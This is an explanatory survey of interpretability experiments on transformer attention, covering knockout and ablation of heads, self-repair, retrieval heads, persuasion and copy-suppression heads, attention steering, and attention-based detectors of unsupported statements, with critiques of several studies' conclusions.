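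Removing a head usually means replacing its output with zeros or an average. Some researchers instead disturb only the head's query, but *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) points out that a head disturbed this way can still add a mixture of values to the residual stream.

Replacing an attention pattern with one from another text is the most direct test of the attention itself, because the value vectors don't change. But the two texts need the same length and format, which *Reversed Attention* (2024) describes as the method's bottleneck.

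Researchers increase a token's attention weight either by adding a constant to its score or by multiplying its weight and rescaling the row. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that the two methods are equivalent, since multiplying the weight by $m$ and rescaling is the same as adding $\ln m$ to the score.

### Backup heads and detours

If an intervention has no effect, the model may still have been using what the researchers removed. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy "Mary" to the output in the sentences where John gives her a drink. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), removing these heads changes what later heads attend to. Backup heads attend more to the name and copy it. "Negative" heads, which lower the probability of the words they attend to, attend less to the name. Both changes make "Mary" more likely again.

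This self-repair is common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in models of various sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers. Removing such a head changes the answer's score by less than the head had contributed. Because of the same problem, the researchers who edited features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had to change many heads at once.

Information can also reach a position indirectly, through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When the question came last in the prompt, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens between the question and the answer, such as punctuation, already contained some of the question's content, and the answer position could still attend to them.

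The choice of layers matters for the same reason. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that blocking attention to a trigger phrase in only the late layers had no effect, because earlier layers had already moved the information. A knockout therefore measures how much the model depends on attending directly to a token in the blocked layers, which can be much less than its total dependence on that token.

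### Recalling facts

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in every head of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

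Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position thus seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and then about the subject.

By then, the vector at the end of the subject contains much more than a name. Geva and colleagues converted it into a ranking of vocabulary words, and close to half of the top 50 were associated with the subject. They traced most of this information to early feed-forward layers. So the link they blocked matters, but mostly because of information those layers added, which a grid showing attention to "Music" leaves out.

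That account of the early layers may not hold for all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contribute more at the end of the subject than the feed-forward layers do.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked about it. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model produced that token, the head's largest weight was on the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

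Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50%, while masking random heads did much less damage. The models failed gradually as more heads were masked. The needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and with some heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, the model made up an answer. Masking also damaged step-by-step reasoning but hardly affected questions that the model answered directly from memory.

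Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the test with random passphrases. Masking 87 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram also set the 32 slowest-turning of the 128 rotary dimensions to zero in retrieval heads, which lowered accuracy to 0.18, compared with 0.98 for 32 random dimensions. This second experiment is better evidence that the attention itself matters, because rotary encoding applies only to queries and keys, so the change should affect where the heads attend but not the values they copy.

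Which heads count as retrieval heads, however, depends on the detection method and the length of the input. Two detection methods agreed on only 22% of the heads in Bayram's Qwen model. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found partly different heads in Qwen3-VL-8B when it used short and long inputs. Masking the heads found on short inputs still reduced retrieval on inputs of over 100,000 tokens to 0% for images and 9.1% for text.

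Retrieval heads may be concentrated in layers that matter more in general, which could by itself make removing them more damaging than removing random heads. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) therefore compared removing retrieval heads with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, using test inputs that had not been used to choose the heads. Removing the retrieval heads still did more damage.

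A head can also attend to one word and help to produce a different one. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes the answer "Yuki". Wu and colleagues' score would miss it because the two words differ. Gema and colleagues instead score a head by what it adds towards the right answer from each position $j$:

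$$\phi_j = u^{\top}\left(\alpha_j W_O v_j\right),$$

where $u$ is the direction that raises the answer's score. They compare the total for the needle with the total for an equally long stretch of the other text. To disable a head, they replace its query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depends on the question. For Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads had these effects on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1:

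| How they chose the heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying score of Wu and colleagues | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer from the needle compared with other text | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, and disabling the heads in the last row didn't affect arithmetic or the recall of well-known facts. But choosing heads by contribution isn't always better than choosing them by attention alone. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for those chosen by contribution.

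### Changing a few weights

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models multiple-choice questions with either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer, and studied cases where the passage changed the model's choice. In Llama 3, a single head in layer 17 had the largest effect on this change. Its OV circuit copies whichever option the head attends to. Sun and colleagues substituted only the attention patterns between the two versions of a prompt, and concluded that persuasion works mainly by redirecting such heads. They found the same mechanism in four model families.

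In this head, more attention to an option makes the model more likely to choose it, but in some other heads it has the opposite effect. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence without its last word. GPT-2 ranked the true answer above the false one in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in 30%. Multiplying the weight that a few heads give to the false answer raised these figures to about 50% in both models, although it changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights and three of Pythia's 270,848. More attention to "Indonesian" made the model less likely to repeat it because these heads suppress the words they attend to.

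Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the effect and did not find it in random heads. When they increased the weights too much, the models became unstable and gave neither answer. They also found that the same heads suppress a true statement when the prompt contains one, so the heads appear to discourage copying whether or not the copied word is correct.

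### Adding attention to many tokens

Other researchers add weight to whole passages, often to make a model follow instructions. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) reduces the weights on everything outside a highlighted passage, but only in selected heads. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) adjusts all heads, but only when the instructions receive less than a target share of attention. It reports consistent improvements on four tasks in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) had more mixed results. Steering attention towards the user's text recovered some of a model's ability to pass needle-in-a-haystack tests, but also had side effects.

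Dangal and Shakya tested whether models use context better when they attend more to punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of". They had some reason to expect this, because in one model, OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions harmed predictions more than replacing other words did, at least at longer distances. They added up to 2 to the attention scores of all punctuation and function-word tokens in every head and layer. Adding 2 raised mean attention at these positions by 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B.

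Performance did not improve as predicted. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B did about 1.6 percentage points better at short distances and 0.3 points worse at long ones, with almost no change overall. Llama-3.2-3B did up to 5 points worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

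This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The check that attention had moved covered only a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The rise in attention was also oddly small, at 24%. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a single row, a rise that small would mean that the favoured tokens already had almost 80% of the weight.

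Dangal and Shakya also say that how quickly attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their figures partly contradict this. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen least in OPT-1.3B, which ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials. Llama-3.2-1B did so in 58.5% of trials, and GPT-2, where attention had fallen most, did so in 10%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this order if the amount of attention mattered.

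### When attention is the same and the answer differs

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked why models use words they have been told to avoid. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. It did so anyway in 5% of samples when the word had been unlikely to begin with (a probability below 0.2), and in 44% when its probability had been at least 0.8. For the latter group, Rana measured attention from the position where the answer begins, averaged over heads and layers:

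| Attention to | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

Across all the prompts, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern is not evidence that attention caused the failures. The paper's first version did not measure the rate among successes.

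The layers' contributions to the forbidden word's score did differ between failures and successes. In the last layer, attention lowered the score by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes, while the feed-forward layer raised it by 12.4 and 9.7. Rana also replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. In successes, doing this in the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The study shows only that the average amount of attention to the instruction doesn't separate failures from successes. Rana did not block that attention, so the model may still need it to follow the instruction.

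### Attention as a warning sign

Attention can help to detect errors even if nobody knows whether it causes them. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect statements that a source text doesn't support. For each head, they compute

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{\alpha}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{\alpha}_{\text{source}} + \bar{\alpha}_{\text{new}}},$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_{\text{source}}$ is the average weight per token of the source text and $\bar{\alpha}_{\text{new}}$ is the average per token the model has generated so far. They trained a logistic regression on the ratios of all 1,024 heads in a Llama 2 model, using labels from GPT-4o.

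The detectors' scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen supported passage above an unsupported one (50% is guessing). An attention-based detector trained on question answering scored 85.3% on summaries, and one trained on summaries scored 82.0% on question answering. Detectors that used the model's internal vectors did about equally well, scoring 83.6% and 84.7%. On fixed windows of eight tokens, the attention-based detectors did better, at about 66% against 58%.

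Chuang and colleagues also had the model generate eight continuations at a time and kept the one their detector rated best. This raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The detector is therefore useful, but the experiment doesn't test whether attention causes errors, because they only chose among continuations and didn't change the attention.

Newer tests are less encouraging. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lookback detector averaged only 51.5% on models it had not been trained on. One reason is that heads in the same position do different things in different models. For one unsupported token, the lookback values of heads in the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of 0.04. The paper's own detector, which doesn't depend on the order of heads within a layer, reached 69.4%, compared with 59.8% for the model's output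 probabilities alone.

Detectors can also pick up clues that have little to do with the source. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that unsupported answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a classifier that saw only the words of the answer reached 84% on one unfiltered dataset. After filtering, seven simple attention statistics reached at most 64% on any of three datasets. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), an attention sink among the generated words draws attention away from the source, so a low share of attention on the source may reflect the sink.

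Attention can predict a model's errors without explaining them, because a faithful explanation has to identify what produced the errors. For example, a model that fails to understand a passage might both attend to it less and invent an answer. Low attention would then predict the error, but forcing the model to attend more would not prevent it. *FlashAttention with Statistics* takes attention from a Qwen3 model as it reads a finished answer, which a different model may have written. If so, the Qwen3 model's attention can't have caused the mistakes in that answer, even if it predicts them well.

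### Why the results diverge

The largest effects come from experiments that cut the model off from information it needs to answer. For example, if a passphrase appears in only one place and the model can't access it, the model can only guess. Adding a moderate amount of attention to common words should have a smaller effect, because it changes how attention is distributed but leaves all the information available.

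Changing all heads at once can also produce opposing effects. In some heads, extra attention to a word makes the model more likely to repeat it, while in others it makes repetition less likely, and a uniform bias strengthens both effects. These opposing effects can't fully explain Dangal and Shakya's results, because *Spotlight Your Instructions* also adjusts all heads and reports improvements. The choice of tokens may matter more, since a task usually depends more on its instructions than on a comma.

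Model size is a less convincing explanation. Dangal and Shakya used models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, but changing two weights was enough to alter the answers of GPT-2, which has only 117 million.

An average across all heads can hide differences in the few that matter. Rana's model has 784 heads. If ten of them gave the forbidden word 0.1 more attention in successes than in failures, the average would differ by only 0.0013, about the size of the gap that Rana measured. Sun and colleagues found that a single head can have a large effect on an answer, so nearly identical averages don't rule out an important difference. Blocking attention to "Do not" and to the forbidden word, one head at a time, would show whether there is one.
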